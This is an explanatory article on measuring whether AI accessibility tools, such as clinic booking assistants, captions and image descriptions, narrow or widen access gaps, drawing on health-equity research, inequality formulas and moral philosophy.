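# Measuring whether AI narrows or widens access gaps for the people it was meant to help

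## What an access gap is and how a helpful tool can widen it

Hospitals, companies and governments often use AI to help people whom existing services serve badly. Speech recognition captions conversations for deaf people, chatbots take questions about benefit claims when the office is shut, and driverless taxis may carry people who cannot drive. Such a tool can help these people and still leave them further behind everyone else, because others usually get the tool too and often benefit more from it. Judging the tool therefore requires measuring both the people it was meant to help and the people they lag behind.

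An access gap is the difference between two groups in getting or completing something, such as a trip, a medical visit or a benefit claim. The target group consists of the people a deployer meant to help, whether or not they use the tool. The comparison group consists of the people whose level of access serves as the yardstick. Suppose a clinic's patients book by phoning reception, the line is always busy, and older patients give up on it more often than younger ones. The clinic installs an AI assistant that takes bookings by phone and through an app, mainly for the older patients' sake. Patients over 75 are then the target group and younger patients the comparison group. If 60% of the over-75s who need a visit get one, against 80% of the younger patients, the access gap is 20 percentage points. (That is the absolute gap; the ratio of the two rates, here 0.75, expresses the relative gap.)

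The target group includes people "whether or not they use the tool", so an 80-year-old who never calls the assistant still belongs to it, despite being missing from the assistant's statistics. The size of the gap also depends on where the analyst draws the group's boundary. *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, a paper on reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health, reports the share of births with a skilled attendant in 46 surveys. On average, coverage differed by 45.0 percentage points between the richest and poorest fifths, and by 52.7 points between the richest and poorest tenths.

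### What to count

Most of these deployments are supposed to serve participation, which means taking part in ordinary life, such as work, travel, care and civic business. The term comes from the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), which the World Health Assembly approved in 2001. *The ICF* (2024), an overview from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines participation as "involvement in a life situation". The classification distinguishes it from impairment, which is a problem in the body, and from activity, which is carrying out a task. For example, pressing the right keys to book a doctor's visit is an activity, while being under the doctor's care is participation. The classification covers only restrictions that arise in the context of health, so it leaves out those due to racial prejudice, for instance. Applying the term to a healthy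 benefit claimant who cannot get through to an office stretches it beyond its original use.

The classification also offers two ways to rate what a person does. Capacity is the highest level a person is likely to reach in a standardised setting, without devices or helpers (WHO, 2007). Performance is what the person does in everyday surroundings, with the devices and help they have there. When performance is lower than capacity, something in those surroundings is limiting what the person does.

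Measurements of AI tools divide along similar lines. A system-level benchmark measures how the system performs. It may be a model score, such as the share of spoken requests that the booking assistant transcribes correctly, or an operational metric, which is a statistic a service records about its own operation, such as the average wait on the phone line. An outcome metric measures what happened to people, such as the share of over-75s needing a visit who had one. A system-level benchmark can improve while the outcome metric stays the same. For example, average waits fall if the most discouraged callers stop ringing.

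### The access chain

People drop out at several points between a service existing and a person benefiting from it. *Patient-centred access to health care* (Levesque, Harris and Russell, 2013) bases its definition of access on a sequence of steps: a person perceives a need, seeks care, reaches it, obtains it and has the need met. It also pairs five features of a service with five abilities of the people it serves. For example, it pairs affordability with the ability to pay, and how easily people can find out about a service with their ability to recognise that they need it. For a technology, six steps are enough: available, affordable, usable, used, completed, useful result.

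For an 82-year-old woman with a painful hip, the service is available if the clinic has appointments and the assistant works in a language she speaks. It is affordable if she can pay for the visit and everything around it. Levesque and colleagues include time and lost income here, and an app adds a smartphone and a data plan. The service is usable if she can hear the synthetic voice, get the assistant to recognise hers, or read the screen.

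Whether she then uses it depends partly on what she knows and whom she trusts, and partly on other people. König, Krukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing intervention- and research-induced inequalities to tackle the digital divide*, note that health professionals have preconceived ideas about whom digital tools suit, which may influence which patients they tell. A receptionist who assumes that an 82-year-old can't cope with the app, for example, may not mention it. The visit is completed when the booking goes through, she gets to the clinic and someone sees her. It has a useful result if it helps her hip. Some writers don't count that last step as part of access. Levesque and colleagues do, because they consider a person's access restricted if the only services she can reach are poor, even if they are close by.

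Losses compound from one step to the next. Tanahashi's framework already contained this idea. The Primary Health Care Performance Initiative (PHCPI) describes the framework's five stages, from availability to effectiveness, and notes that the share of people with effective coverage depends on the coverage reached at earlier stages. If 90% of the people who reach each of the six steps get through it, 53% (0.9 to the sixth power) end up with the benefit. A manager in charge of any one step would probably think 90% respectable. The table compares this group with one in which 95% get through each step, starting with 10,000 people in each group who need a visit.

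| Step | Target group left (90% per step) | Comparison group left (95% per step) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 9,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Affordable | 8,100 | 9,025 | 925 |
| Usable | 7,290 | 8,574 | 1,284 |
| Used | 6,561 | 8,145 | 1,584 |
| Completed | 5,905 | 7,738 | 1,833 |
| Useful result | 5,314 | 7,351 | 2,037 |

A five-point difference at each step has become a twenty-point difference by the end. Multiplying is valid only for conditional rates like these. If a clinic ran six separate surveys and found in each that 90% of all patients could manage a different step, the share who could manage all six might be anything from 40% (if a different tenth fails each time) to 90% (if the same tenth fails every time). Failures probably overlap, since a patient without a smartphone may well lack a car too.

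Fixing one step also helps less than one might hope. If the assistant raised the over-75s' success rate at the booking step from 90% to 100%, the share who have a useful visit would rise from 53% to 59%.

### How everyone can gain while the gap grows

Suppose that without the assistant (the counterfactual), 50% of younger patients and 40% of over-75s would end up with a useful visit. Using the assistant raises a patient's chance by 20 points at any age, but 80% of the younger patients use it and only 30% of the over-75s do. The younger group's rate therefore rises by 16 points to 66%, and the older group's by 6 points to 46%. The gap has doubled from 10 points to 20, even though both groups are better off. Someone who cares only about how the over-75s are doing could reasonably be pleased with this result.

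The older patients' rate can also fall outright, though, because the assistant books appointments but doesn't create any. If the clinic has 100 appointments a week and more than 100 people want them, every slot that an app user takes at six in the morning is gone when the phone callers start at nine.

The scoping review *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health* quotes a study of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Before statins, better-off people were more likely than poorer people to have high cholesterol. After the drugs spread, better-off people were less likely to have it. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with higher incomes took statins more often, even after allowing for clinical need. The pattern could reverse in this way only because the drugs worked.

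### The inverse care law and the inverse equity hypothesis

The general pattern is much older than AI. In *The Inverse Care Law*, Tudor Hart (1971), a general practitioner in South Wales, argued that good care tends to be scarcest where people need it most, and that this holds most completely where market forces are least restricted. He wrote that family doctors in the places with the most sickness had more patients and less hospital support, and inherited worse habits of practice.

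His evidence included mortality figures, with infant deaths 37% below the average in the professional class and 38% above it in the unskilled manual class. It also included surveys by Ann Cartwright, one of which found that 80% of doctors' surgeries in mainly working-class areas dated from before 1900, against fewer than half in middle-class areas. Much of the rest was what he called "massive but mostly non-statistical evidence", including what he had seen in the practices where he worked. The evidence that doctors and buildings were unevenly spread is fairly solid. He based his claim about markets on the history of the National Health Service, without a test that could isolate their effect, and he granted that food, housing and work affect who falls ill and dies more than medical care does.

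Tudor Hart also had to explain why working-class patients under 45 saw their doctors more often than middle-class patients of the same age. Rein, whose work he was disputing, had used high consultation rates among the poor to argue that the service had no significant class gradient. Tudor Hart thought that more of the working-class visits were administrative and involved less medical care. Counts of visits or bookings can't settle such a dispute, because a high count could reflect greater sickness, better service, or visits that achieve little.

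On his account, the early health service improved care for all classes and moved doctors towards the areas that lacked them. By 1961 that movement had reversed, and over the next six years the share of people in England and Wales living in areas short of doctors doubled from 17% to 34%. *The Persistence of the Inverse Care Law*, published in the *British Journal of General Practice* almost half a century after his article, treats the law as still in force. It adds that Tudor Hart came to regret a phrase that had entered the vocabulary without leading to effective action.

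In *Explaining trends in inequities*, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) proposed the inverse equity hypothesis to explain how gaps change over time, whereas the inverse care law describes where care is. Under their hypothesis, new health programmes reach better-off people first and the poor later, so the gap grows at the start. It shrinks only when the rich have little left to gain and the poor get more access. The team examined three Brazilian data sets on child health and found that relative gaps had both grown and shrunk over time, while health improved in absolute terms among rich and poor. Taken alone, this is modest support, because the hypothesis allows gaps to grow, hold steady or shrink, and data can count against it only if it specifies when each will happen.

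In *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017) used 286 national surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to compare the share of births that took place in a health facility across five wealth groups. Absolute gaps were widest where national coverage was around 50%. This is partly arithmetic, since there can be no gap when nobody or everybody has a service. But the group that stood apart also changed with coverage. At low coverage, the richest fifth was well ahead of the rest, while from about 60% upwards, the main pattern was the poorest fifth trailing behind everyone else. The team therefore recommended removing barriers that hold back most of the population when coverage is low, and targeting the particular groups left behind when it is higher.

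### When catching up fails

An access gap does not always narrow with time. Victora, Barros and colleagues (2012), in *How changes in coverage affect equity in maternal and child health interventions*, compared two surveys, nine years apart on average, in each of 35 countries. Where coverage rose fast, the gap between rich and poor tended to narrow, and the poorest fifth made the largest gains. Where coverage rose slowly or not at all, it stagnated in most wealth groups and fell in some. In Zimbabwe, the share of births with a skilled attendant fell by 2 points nationally and by 12 points in the poorest fifth. Averaged over all 35 countries, that share rose by 7.6 points, but the absolute gap between the top and bottom of the wealth scale hardly changed.

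Reaching poor households could easily be the cause of fast national progress rather than its result, because a country that works to reach its poorest households will raise its national coverage quickly. The researchers also checked whether gaps narrowed simply because rich households had little room left to improve, and their data did not support that explanation. The newest intervention they studied, insecticide-treated bednets for children, is the nearest parallel to a recently launched AI tool. Average coverage was only 20%, and use was higher among richer households in 20 of 21 countries. Yet the countries that made rapid progress had raised coverage by about the same amount in every wealth group, so a long head start for the rich is avoidable even when an intervention is new.

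How a service reaches people seems to matter as well as how fast. In Matlab, Bangladesh, a research centre provided health services in one area and the government in another. *Does health intervention improve socioeconomic inequalities of neonatal, infant and child mortality?* found that in the centre's area the rich–poor gap in child deaths shrank considerably, but the gap in newborn deaths grew, and by more than in the government's area. The centre had begun its maternity care programme in the community in the late 1980s and moved it into health facilities in 1996. The study tentatively suggests that this move widened the newborn gap because richer families used the facility services more.

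Late adopters can also fail to catch up because early adopters have moved on to something newer. *The line is drawn, the fate is cast*, a 2026 study of when people in urban and rural China have their first health check-ups, discusses the idea that new technologies can replace older ones as the source of a gap. The gap then persists even though each technology eventually spreads. A clinic that changed its booking app every couple of years might never leave the early, unequal phase.

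Researchers call a gap that a well-meant programme itself produces an "intervention-generated inequality". In *Understanding Emerging Digital Health Disparities*, Greenhalgh, Veinot and Husain apply the term to digital health, where social disadvantage can enter the technology, for instance as algorithmic bias. König and colleagues use "intervention-induced" for much the same thing, and urge researchers to look for inequalities in who enrols and who stays engaged, as well as in whom the programme works for.

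The last of these is easy to miss, but there is trial evidence for it. König and colleagues cite a review of digital programmes for physical activity that found 19 randomised trials reporting effects by socioeconomic status. The programmes helped better-off participants but not poorer ones. All the participants had already enrolled, so unequal uptake in the wider population cannot fully explain the difference. However, physical activity is a narrow field, and most of the trials come from rich Western countries. It is unclear how far the result applies to an AI booking line.

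Sleaby, Furler and Sanci (2026), in *Digital health inequity in Australian primary care*, apply both Tudor Hart's law and the inverse equity hypothesis to digital tools and AI in general practice. They cite an index that classes 20.6% of Australians as digitally "excluded" or "highly excluded", and they acknowledge that there is little evidence so far on how digital tools affect quality of care or patients. They also raise a possibility that the inverse equity hypothesis does not cover, which is that people who can afford it might keep seeing a clinician while everyone else gets the AI. Poorer patients would then be the early adopters, and high uptake in the target group would be a sign of the gap.

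### Barriers that only the target group faces

All of these cases involve things that help anyone who gets them. A tool that removes a barrier only the target group faces works differently. Suppose the clinic takes bookings only by phone and the target group is its deaf patients. Hearing patients pass each of the six steps at 90%, so 53% of them end up with a useful visit. Deaf patients do equally well on five steps, but only 30% can manage the phone line, perhaps through a relative, so 18% end up with a useful visit. An assistant that takes bookings by text raises that step to 90% for deaf patients, which brings their overall rate to 53%. The hearing patients' rate stays the same because the phone wasn't what stopped them, so the 35-point gap closes without first widening.

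WHO's guide to the ICF says that devices and personal assistance do not alter an impairment but may remove the limits on what a person can do. The CDC overview illustrates this with two men who have the same spinal cord injury. One, aged 30, faces barriers in public transport and building design, and has restricted participation in employment and in using public transport. The other, aged 35, has no problems participating in work, sport or leisure, thanks to technology, building design, his education and his family. These are teaching examples, and they don't show how often a device makes so much difference, or how much of the second man's participation is due to technology and how much to his family.

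Removing a barrier closes the gap completely only if no other barriers remain. Deaf patients who can now book by text may still have no interpreter at the appointment. If 60% of both deaf and hearing patients attend, but only 45% of the deaf patients who attend get a useful result, compared with 90% of the hearing patients, the overall rates are 27% and 54%. The clinic's booking figures will look excellent because they don't include this difference.

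## How to calculate whether a gap has grown or shrunk

Analysts commonly express an access gap in three ways. Let *c* be the share of the comparison group who succeed at something, such as getting a visit they need, and let *t* be the same share for the target group.

- Absolute gap = *c* − *t*, in percentage points. It is 0 when the groups are level.
- Ratio of success rates = *t* ÷ *c*. It is 1 when the groups are level, and lower when the target group is behind.
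- Ratio of failure rates = (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *c*). It is 1 when the groups are level, and higher when the target group is behind.

At the clinic where 80% of younger patients and 60% of over-75s get the visit they need, the failure ratio is 2.0, meaning older patients are twice as likely to go without.

### When the formulas disagree

Suppose a service's success rate rises from 80% to 90% for the comparison group and from 40% to 48% for the target group after an AI tool arrives. This example treats the rates before and after as the rates without and with the tool, which is a large assumption in practice. The absolute gap widens from 40 points to 42. The success ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.53, because the target group's success rate grew by a fifth and the comparison group's by only an eighth. The failure ratio worsens from 3.0 to 5.2, because the comparison group's failure rate halved while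 the target group's fell by 13%.

The table shows how the verdicts change with the target group's final rate, if the comparison group still ends at 90%.

| Target group's final rate | Success ratio (was 0.50) | Absolute gap (was 40 points) | Failure ratio (was 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Worse | Wider | Worse |
| 45% to 50% | Better | Wider | Worse |
| 50% to 70% | Better | Narrower | Worse |
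| Above 70% | Better | Narrower | Better |

Barros and Victora (2013), in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to inequalities in maternal, newborn and child health care, drew similar zones for the absolute gap and the success ratio. They treat the two as complementary and recommend reporting at least one absolute and one relative measure. The failure ratio can be a much stricter test. Here, the target group has to gain more than 30 points to pass it when the comparison group gains 10.

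The formulas always line up in this order when both groups' success rates rise and the target group stays behind. A better failure ratio guarantees a narrower absolute gap, which guarantees a better success ratio, but neither guarantee works in reverse. This follows from algebra that Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) worked out for disease rates in *Measuring health disparities*. By their condition, the success ratio in the example would have worsened only if the absolute gap had widened by more than 8 points (the original 40-point gap times the target group's 20% growth), but it widened by 2. A vendor looking for good news will therefore prefer the success ratio and a critic the failure ratio, which is a good reason to choose the measures before seeing the results.

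A gap can shrink in absolute terms while growing in relative terms. Moonesinghe and Beckles describe infant deaths in the United States, where the absolute gap between Black and White babies fell from 17.1 per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988, while the Black rate went from 64% above the White rate to 107% above it.

Measuring failures instead of successes changes the ratio between two groups but not the size of the absolute gap. In a made-up example from WHO's *Chapter 20. Pairwise summary measures of health inequality*, 75% of urban children and 15% of rural children get a vaccine. Urban children are 5.0 times as likely to have it, and rural children are 3.4 times as likely to lack it. WHO advises reporting both versions where possible. For a service that nearly everyone gets, the failure ratio is usually more informative. If 99% of one group and 95% of the other complete a benefit claim,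 the success ratio is 0.96, but the second group fails five times as often.

The overall level also limits how large a gap can be. Two groups of equal size whose rates average 99% can't be more than 2 points apart. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling and colleagues (2007) found that both differences and ratios vary with the overall level of the outcome, but that the level doesn't fully determine either. They reject the idea that relative gaps must grow as death rates fall, since some countries have avoided this. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* recounts Mackenbach and colleagues' argument that a smaller absolute difference should count as success because relative differences are harder to reduce while health is improving. That difficulty doesn't justify leaving the ratio out of the report.

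Many studies use a fourth measure, the odds ratio, because common statistical software produces it. The odds are successes divided by failures, so a 75% rate means odds of 3. *Monitoring trends in socioeconomic health inequalities* warns that trends in odds ratios can mislead when an outcome is common. In its hypothetical example, the smoking rate falls from 75% to 60% in a low social class and from 60% to 43% in a high one. The ratio of the rates rises from 1.25 to 1.40, while the odds ratio stays at about 2. A reader who took the odds ratio to mean "twice as likely" would overestimate the relative gap and miss its growth.

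### How a rising average hides exclusion

A deployer often publishes a single overall rate. That rate is each group's rate weighted by its share of the population, so if the shares stay fixed, the change in it is each group's change weighted the same way:

Overall change = (comparison share × comparison change) + (target share × target change)

Suppose 90% of a service's users are in the comparison group and 10% are in the target group. The comparison group's success rate rises from 80% to 92%, and the target group's falls from 50% to 45%. The average rises from 77% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50) to 87.3% (0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 45), because the comparison group's gain adds 10.8 points and the target group's loss subtracts only 0.5. But the absolute gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 47.

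The average would still have risen to 82.8% if the new system had shut out everyone in the target group. A ride-hailing company's average wait or a benefit agency's completion rate can likewise improve while disabled riders or claimants fare worse, if they are a small share of the total.

In the vaccination figures for Ethiopia in WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*, the share of one-year-olds with three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine rose from about 53% in the 2016 survey to 62% in 2019, with regions weighted by population. In the Somali region, which had around one in twenty of the children, the share fell from 36% to 26%. Some of that fall may be chance, since a survey reaches few one-year-olds in a small region, but someone who saw only the national figure would not know to check.

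WHO points out that weighting is partly an ethical choice. A weighted measure treats all individuals equally, while an unweighted one treats all groups equally, which keeps a small minority from being overlooked. In WHO's example, an unweighted comparison shows how people experiencing homelessness fare against everyone else, but it would miss a doubling of their number. The simple remedy is to publish each group's rate and size next to the average.

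### Simpson's paradox and changing groups

A target group's rate is an average across its subgroups, so it can rise even when the rate in every subgroup falls, or the reverse. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it can happen when the mix of people in the group changes between two measurements.

The table follows 1,000 over-75s who contact the clinic for a visit. Some have a relative who helps them book, and others have no help. The last two columns show two possible results of introducing the AI assistant.

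| Over-75s who contact the clinic | Before | After: more come without help | After: fewer come without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a helper | 560 of 800 seen (70%) | 375 of 500 seen (75%) | 627 of 950 seen (66%) |
| Without a helper | 60 of 200 seen (30%) | 200 of 500 seen (40%) | 12 of 50 seen (24%) |
| All | 620 of 1,000 seen (62%) | 575 of 1,000 seen (57.5%) | 639 of 1,000 seen (63.9%) |

In the middle column, the assistant works better for both subgroups and encourages people who had given up on the phone line to try again. The overall rate falls because a larger share of patients now find booking hard. In the last column, the assistant does worse for both subgroups, but the overall rate rises because most of the unaided patients are driven away.

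One remedy, which statisticians call standardisation, is to apply the new success rates to the old mix of patients. With 80% of patients having a helper, the overall rate becomes 68% in the good case (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40) and 57.6% in the bad one, so both rates now change in the right direction. But standardisation also removes the effect of changes in who reaches the clinic, which the evaluator wants to know. The number of unaided patients seen went from 60 to 200 in one case and from 60 to 12 in the other, and the assistant may have caused both changes. A rate calculated over everyone who needs a visit, whether or not they contact the clinic, would include that effect.

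A group's average can also change because people move in or out of the group. WHO gives the example of the healthiest rural residents moving to the city, which lowers average health in the countryside without making anyone ill. This problem is common with technology because analysts often define the target group by what people lack. For example, a clinic might have 1,000 patients without smartphones, half of whom get the visits they need. If the 400 better connected patients then buy phones, and 65% of them were already getting visits, the rate among the remaining 600 is 40%. That is ten points lower, although no patient is getting more or fewer visits. Analysts can avoid this by following the same people over time or by fixing the group's membership at the start.

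### Income bands and other ordered groups

Comparing the richest fifth of a population with the poorest leaves out the three-fifths in between. When groups have a natural order, as income bands do, two measures can include every group. The slope index of inequality is the difference between the two ends of a line fitted to every group's rate. The concentration index measures how far successes cluster towards the top or bottom of the order.

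Both start by ranking people from 0 (poorest) to 1 (richest) and placing each group at the midpoint of the range it covers, so five equal groups sit at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the calculations using Barros and Victora's example of measles vaccination in Nigeria in 2008.

| Wealth fifth | Vaccinated (%) | Midpoint rank *X* | 2*X* − 1 | Product of the rate and 2*X* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
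| Poorest | 17 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −13.6 |
| Second | 28 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −11.2 |
| Middle | 41 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 58 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 23.2 |
| Richest | 75 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 60.0 |

To calculate the slope index, Barros and Victora fitted a straight line to the rates. The line ran from 7.6% at rank 0, the poorest person, to 80% at rank 1, the richest. The slope index is the difference, 72.4 points. It is larger than the 58-point gap between the top and bottom fifths because the line extends to the poorest and richest individuals. The relative index of inequality divides the top value by the bottom one, giving 10.6.

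A straight line can run below 0% or above 100%, so Barros and Victora strongly advise using logistic regression, which fits a curve that stays within those limits. The slope index then becomes 66.8 and the relative index drops to 6.4. The relative index is much more sensitive to the choice of model because it divides by the small fitted value at the bottom of the scale.

To get the absolute concentration index, the analyst averages the last column of the table, weighting by group size, which gives 11.7 points. Dividing by the overall vaccination rate (43.8%) and multiplying by 100 gives the relative concentration index, 26.7. (Barros and Victora report 26.5, and rounding could explain the difference.) Zero means vaccinations are spread without regard to income, and a positive number means they are concentrated among the rich. Here the poorest fifth has about 8% of the vaccinated children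 and the richest fifth has 34%. The index's value has no everyday meaning, which Barros and Victora consider its main drawback.

Like the simple ratio, the relative concentration index depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. For unvaccinated Nigerian children, it is −20.8. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* says an index meets the "mirror" condition if its values for successes and failures are the same size with opposite signs. It warns that with a relative index, conclusions about changes over time can depend on which of the two is counted.

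Neither index suits every target group. Deaf and hearing patients have no rank order, so the simple formulas are the right way to compare them. A very small group at the bottom also has little influence on a weighted index. In Indonesia in 2017, skilled staff attended 43.0% of births to mothers with no education and 95.6% of births to the most educated, a gap of 52.6 points. WHO's *Chapter 21. Complex summary measures of health inequality* calculates a slope index of only 27.5 points from the same data, because mothers with no education had just 1.1% of the births. Both figures are correct, but someone trying to reach those mothers needs the 52.6-point gap.

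*Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door* (Rayan and Kimiagari, 2026) applied the slope index to American survey data on digital health. The share of adults whose provider or insurer had offered them online access to their medical records rose from 61.4% in 2017 to 72.0% in 2020. Over the same period, the slope index by education rose from 24.9 points to 46.2, and the relative index rose from 1.55 to 1.90. Dividing the slope index by one less than the relative index gives the rate at the bottom of the line, and adding the slope index to that gives the rate at the top. The rate rose from about 45% to 51% at the least educated end and from about 70% to 98% at the most educated end. Someone who saw only the national rate would have seen an improvement and missed the growing gap. The slope index by income hardly changed, so the result also depends on whether people are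 ranked by education or income. The study does not identify the causes of these trends, and its last year was the first of the pandemic.

### Levelling down, and gaps that widen while everyone gains

All these formulas share a weakness, which is that they can show a gap narrowing when nobody has gained anything. If the comparison group's rate falls from 80% to 60% and the target group's stays at 40%, the absolute gap halves, the success ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and the failure ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.5. Philosophers call narrowing a gap this way "levelling down".

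In Rayan and Kimiagari's figures for home broadband, the absolute gap by income narrowed slightly while access fell for both rich and poor. The slope index fell from 27.1 points to 26.2, as estimated access dropped from about 71% to 48% among the richest and from about 44% to 22% among the poorest. The relative index rose from 1.62 to 2.20 because the poor had lost proportionally more. Rayan and Kimiagari caution that the survey question doesn't capture every way of getting online, so the fall may be partly an artefact, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

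Whether levelling down counts as progress, and whether a wider gap matters when everyone gains, are questions about values. Three positions in moral philosophy lead to different answers.

Some egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so they must say that levelling down makes things better in one respect. Critics find this absurd when nobody benefits. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. An egalitarian can also value access itself, and judge that the younger patients' loss outweighs the gain in equality. When both groups gain but the gap widens, the egalitarian regards the wider gap as bad, though the gains may outweigh it. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that the scope of egalitarian principles depends on the different ways in which inequality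 can be bad. Inequality could be bad in a practical way at a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, where one group's head start leaves fewer slots for the other.

An egalitarian evaluator would report the absolute gap, both ratios and each group's own rate, so that readers can see whether a gap shrank because the better-off group did worse. On the choice of reference point, WHO notes that comparing every group with the best-performing one encourages the others to catch up, while comparing them with the average allows some loss among groups above it.

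The worse off a person is, the more weight prioritarians give to benefiting them. PhilPapers' *priority and prioritarianism* explains that, on the standard version, "worse off" refers to a person's absolute level over a whole life, so other people's gains don't make anyone worse off in this sense. A prioritarian normally sees nothing good in levelling down, and welcomes a change that benefits everyone even if the gap widens. Some philosophers dispute that prioritarianism avoids finding value in levelling down. *Prioritarianism* (2014) sets out an argument by Persson that levelling down raises the average moral value of the remaining benefits, because it removes the ones that count least. But a prioritarian who cares about the total rather than the average can accept this and still call levelling down a loss.

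A prioritarian evaluator would report how much each group gained or lost and how much extra weight the target group's changes receive. In the earlier example, where 90% of users gained 12 points and the target group, the other 10%, lost 5, the loss outweighs the gain only if a target-group member's access counts more than 21.6 times as much as anyone else's (10.8 ÷ 0.5). Few people would set the weight that high, so this method can favor a tool that reduces access for the people it was meant to help. However, prioritarianism is concerned with individuals, and group rates describe them only crudely. A missed visit may harm a housebound patient far more than a healthy commuter, so the evaluator should look at who lost access before choosing a weight.

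The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the sufficiency view in 1987. It holds that each person should have enough, and that inequality above that threshold has no moral importance. If "enough" means getting the visit one needs, levelling down is a setback here because 20 more in every 100 younger patients now go without. A gap that widens while both groups gain is progress because fewer people fall short.

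A sufficiency evaluator counts the people below the threshold and, where possible, measures how far below it they are. The evaluator should break the count down by group. Among 1,000 users in the same 90–10 example, the number going without falls from 230 to 127 overall but rises from 50 to 55 in the target group.

The evaluator also has to defend the threshold, which is harder when outcomes come in degrees. For example, someone has to decide whether a visit after six weeks is enough. WHO notes that a fixed target reveals little if every group is far below it or already past it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles and found that many came without guidance on where to set a meaningful threshold.

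## Benchmark scores and completed tasks in AI accessibility tools

A correctly calculated gap is of little use if its underlying rates measure the wrong thing. This is a particular risk with AI accessibility tools, because each main kind has a standard score that is easy to mistake for an outcome. Developers score captions by word error rate, image descriptions by answer accuracy, and agents that operate software by task success. These benchmarks measure the system's performance, not outcomes such as whether a deaf patient understood the nurse or a blind claimant sent the right form.

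### Word error rate

To calculate word error rate, an analyst lines up a caption with a correct transcript and counts the words that the software replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions).

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose a nurse tells a deaf patient, "Do not take the white tablets before your scan tomorrow." The table shows two possible captions for this ten-word sentence.

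| Caption | Errors | Word error rate | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Um do not take white tablet before your scan tomorrow | 1 insertion, 1 deletion, 1 substitution | 30% | The right instruction |
| Do take the white tablets before your scan tomorrow | 1 deletion | 10% | The opposite instruction |

The dangerous caption has a third of the harmless caption's error rate because the formula gives "not" the same weight as "the". *OpenWER* (2026), a paper on speech recognition metrics, cites a 2023 attempt to model how important each word in a conversation is, in order to improve live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers.

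Some evidence suggests that the plain error rate of captions tracks what viewers experience. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), focus groups rated how understandable four captioned video excerpts were on a scale from 1 to 7. The captions had error rates of 2.2%, 4.9%, 9.5% and 14.7%. Participants rated each of the two excerpts with the most accurate captions significantly higher than each of the other two.

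However, each error rate came with a different excerpt, so the content may explain part of the difference. A rating also captures only the viewer's impression. Someone who read "Do take the white tablets" would probably call it understandable, even if the speaker had said not to take them. A comprehension test would check whether the viewer knew what to do with the tablets. The focus groups also cared about things that word error rate usually ignores. On average, they rated the importance of accuracy at 6.2 out of 7, capitalisation at 5.9, punctuation at 5.5 and delay at 5.4.

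Captions with many errors can still satisfy people. *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication* tested speech recognition in ten mock clinic sessions with people who have hearing loss. The software made about one error for every six to eight words the mock doctor spoke (12.7% to 16.7%). Participants generally found it accurate enough, but they worried about medical vocabulary, and drug names are hard to guess from context.

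Names caused similar trouble for Pam, a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that weakens the muscles, including those used for speech. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* followed her use of an app trained on her voice. The app rated its accuracy as "medium", meaning an average error rate of 15% to 35%. The researcher transcribed the sessions and found a rate of 38% to 53%. Only 26.5% to 49.1% of the captions in a session kept Pam's meaning, and the captions lost the meaning of 44% to 83% of the proper nouns.

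Pam then recorded extra samples for 50 proper nouns, including names of family and friends. Average meaning loss fell to 24% in utterances containing a noun she had recorded. These results come from one speaker, so they don't give a rate for anyone else. But they show that an evaluator can count preserved meaning directly, and that a few extra recordings can help with the words a person most needs.

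The same error rate can also harm some viewers more than others. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) collected 4,832 ratings of video clips from 216 regular caption users, of whom 57% used audio along with the captions. Participants who identified as Deaf were less likely to do so. A viewer who hears some of the speech may notice when a caption leaves out the word "not", but one who relies entirely on the text can't check it against the audio. A single error rate for all caption users would not show that difference.

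### Image descriptions that a blind user cannot check

In many image benchmarks, a model answers questions about photographs and is scored against people's answers. Under one common rule, ten people answer each question, and the model gets full credit if its answer matches at least three of theirs. Answer accuracy is the average credit over all the questions.

Accuracy measured as the share of correct answers treats all other responses alike. Suppose two tools each read 90 of 100 medicine labels correctly. On the other ten, the first tool misreads two and asks the user to move the camera for eight, while the second confidently misreads all ten. Both score 90%, but the second gives a blind user five times as many incorrect readings.

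*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), from the American Foundation for the Blind, reports on a 2025 survey of how Americans use AI accessibility tools. Among 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI image descriptions, 93% used them to read text and 51% used them at least daily. One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because the medication was topical, but if it had been a box of pills, the participant might have had no reason to doubt the answer.

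In that group, 61 people (21%) said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind users can't check an image and some rely on descriptions for higher-stakes matters such as medical or financial papers. Blind users also had many more chances to meet a harmful error, since only 9% of sighted users used the descriptions daily, so the survey doesn't show that each use was riskier for blind users. But people can report only the errors they noticed, so the survey probably undercounts harm most among those least able to check.

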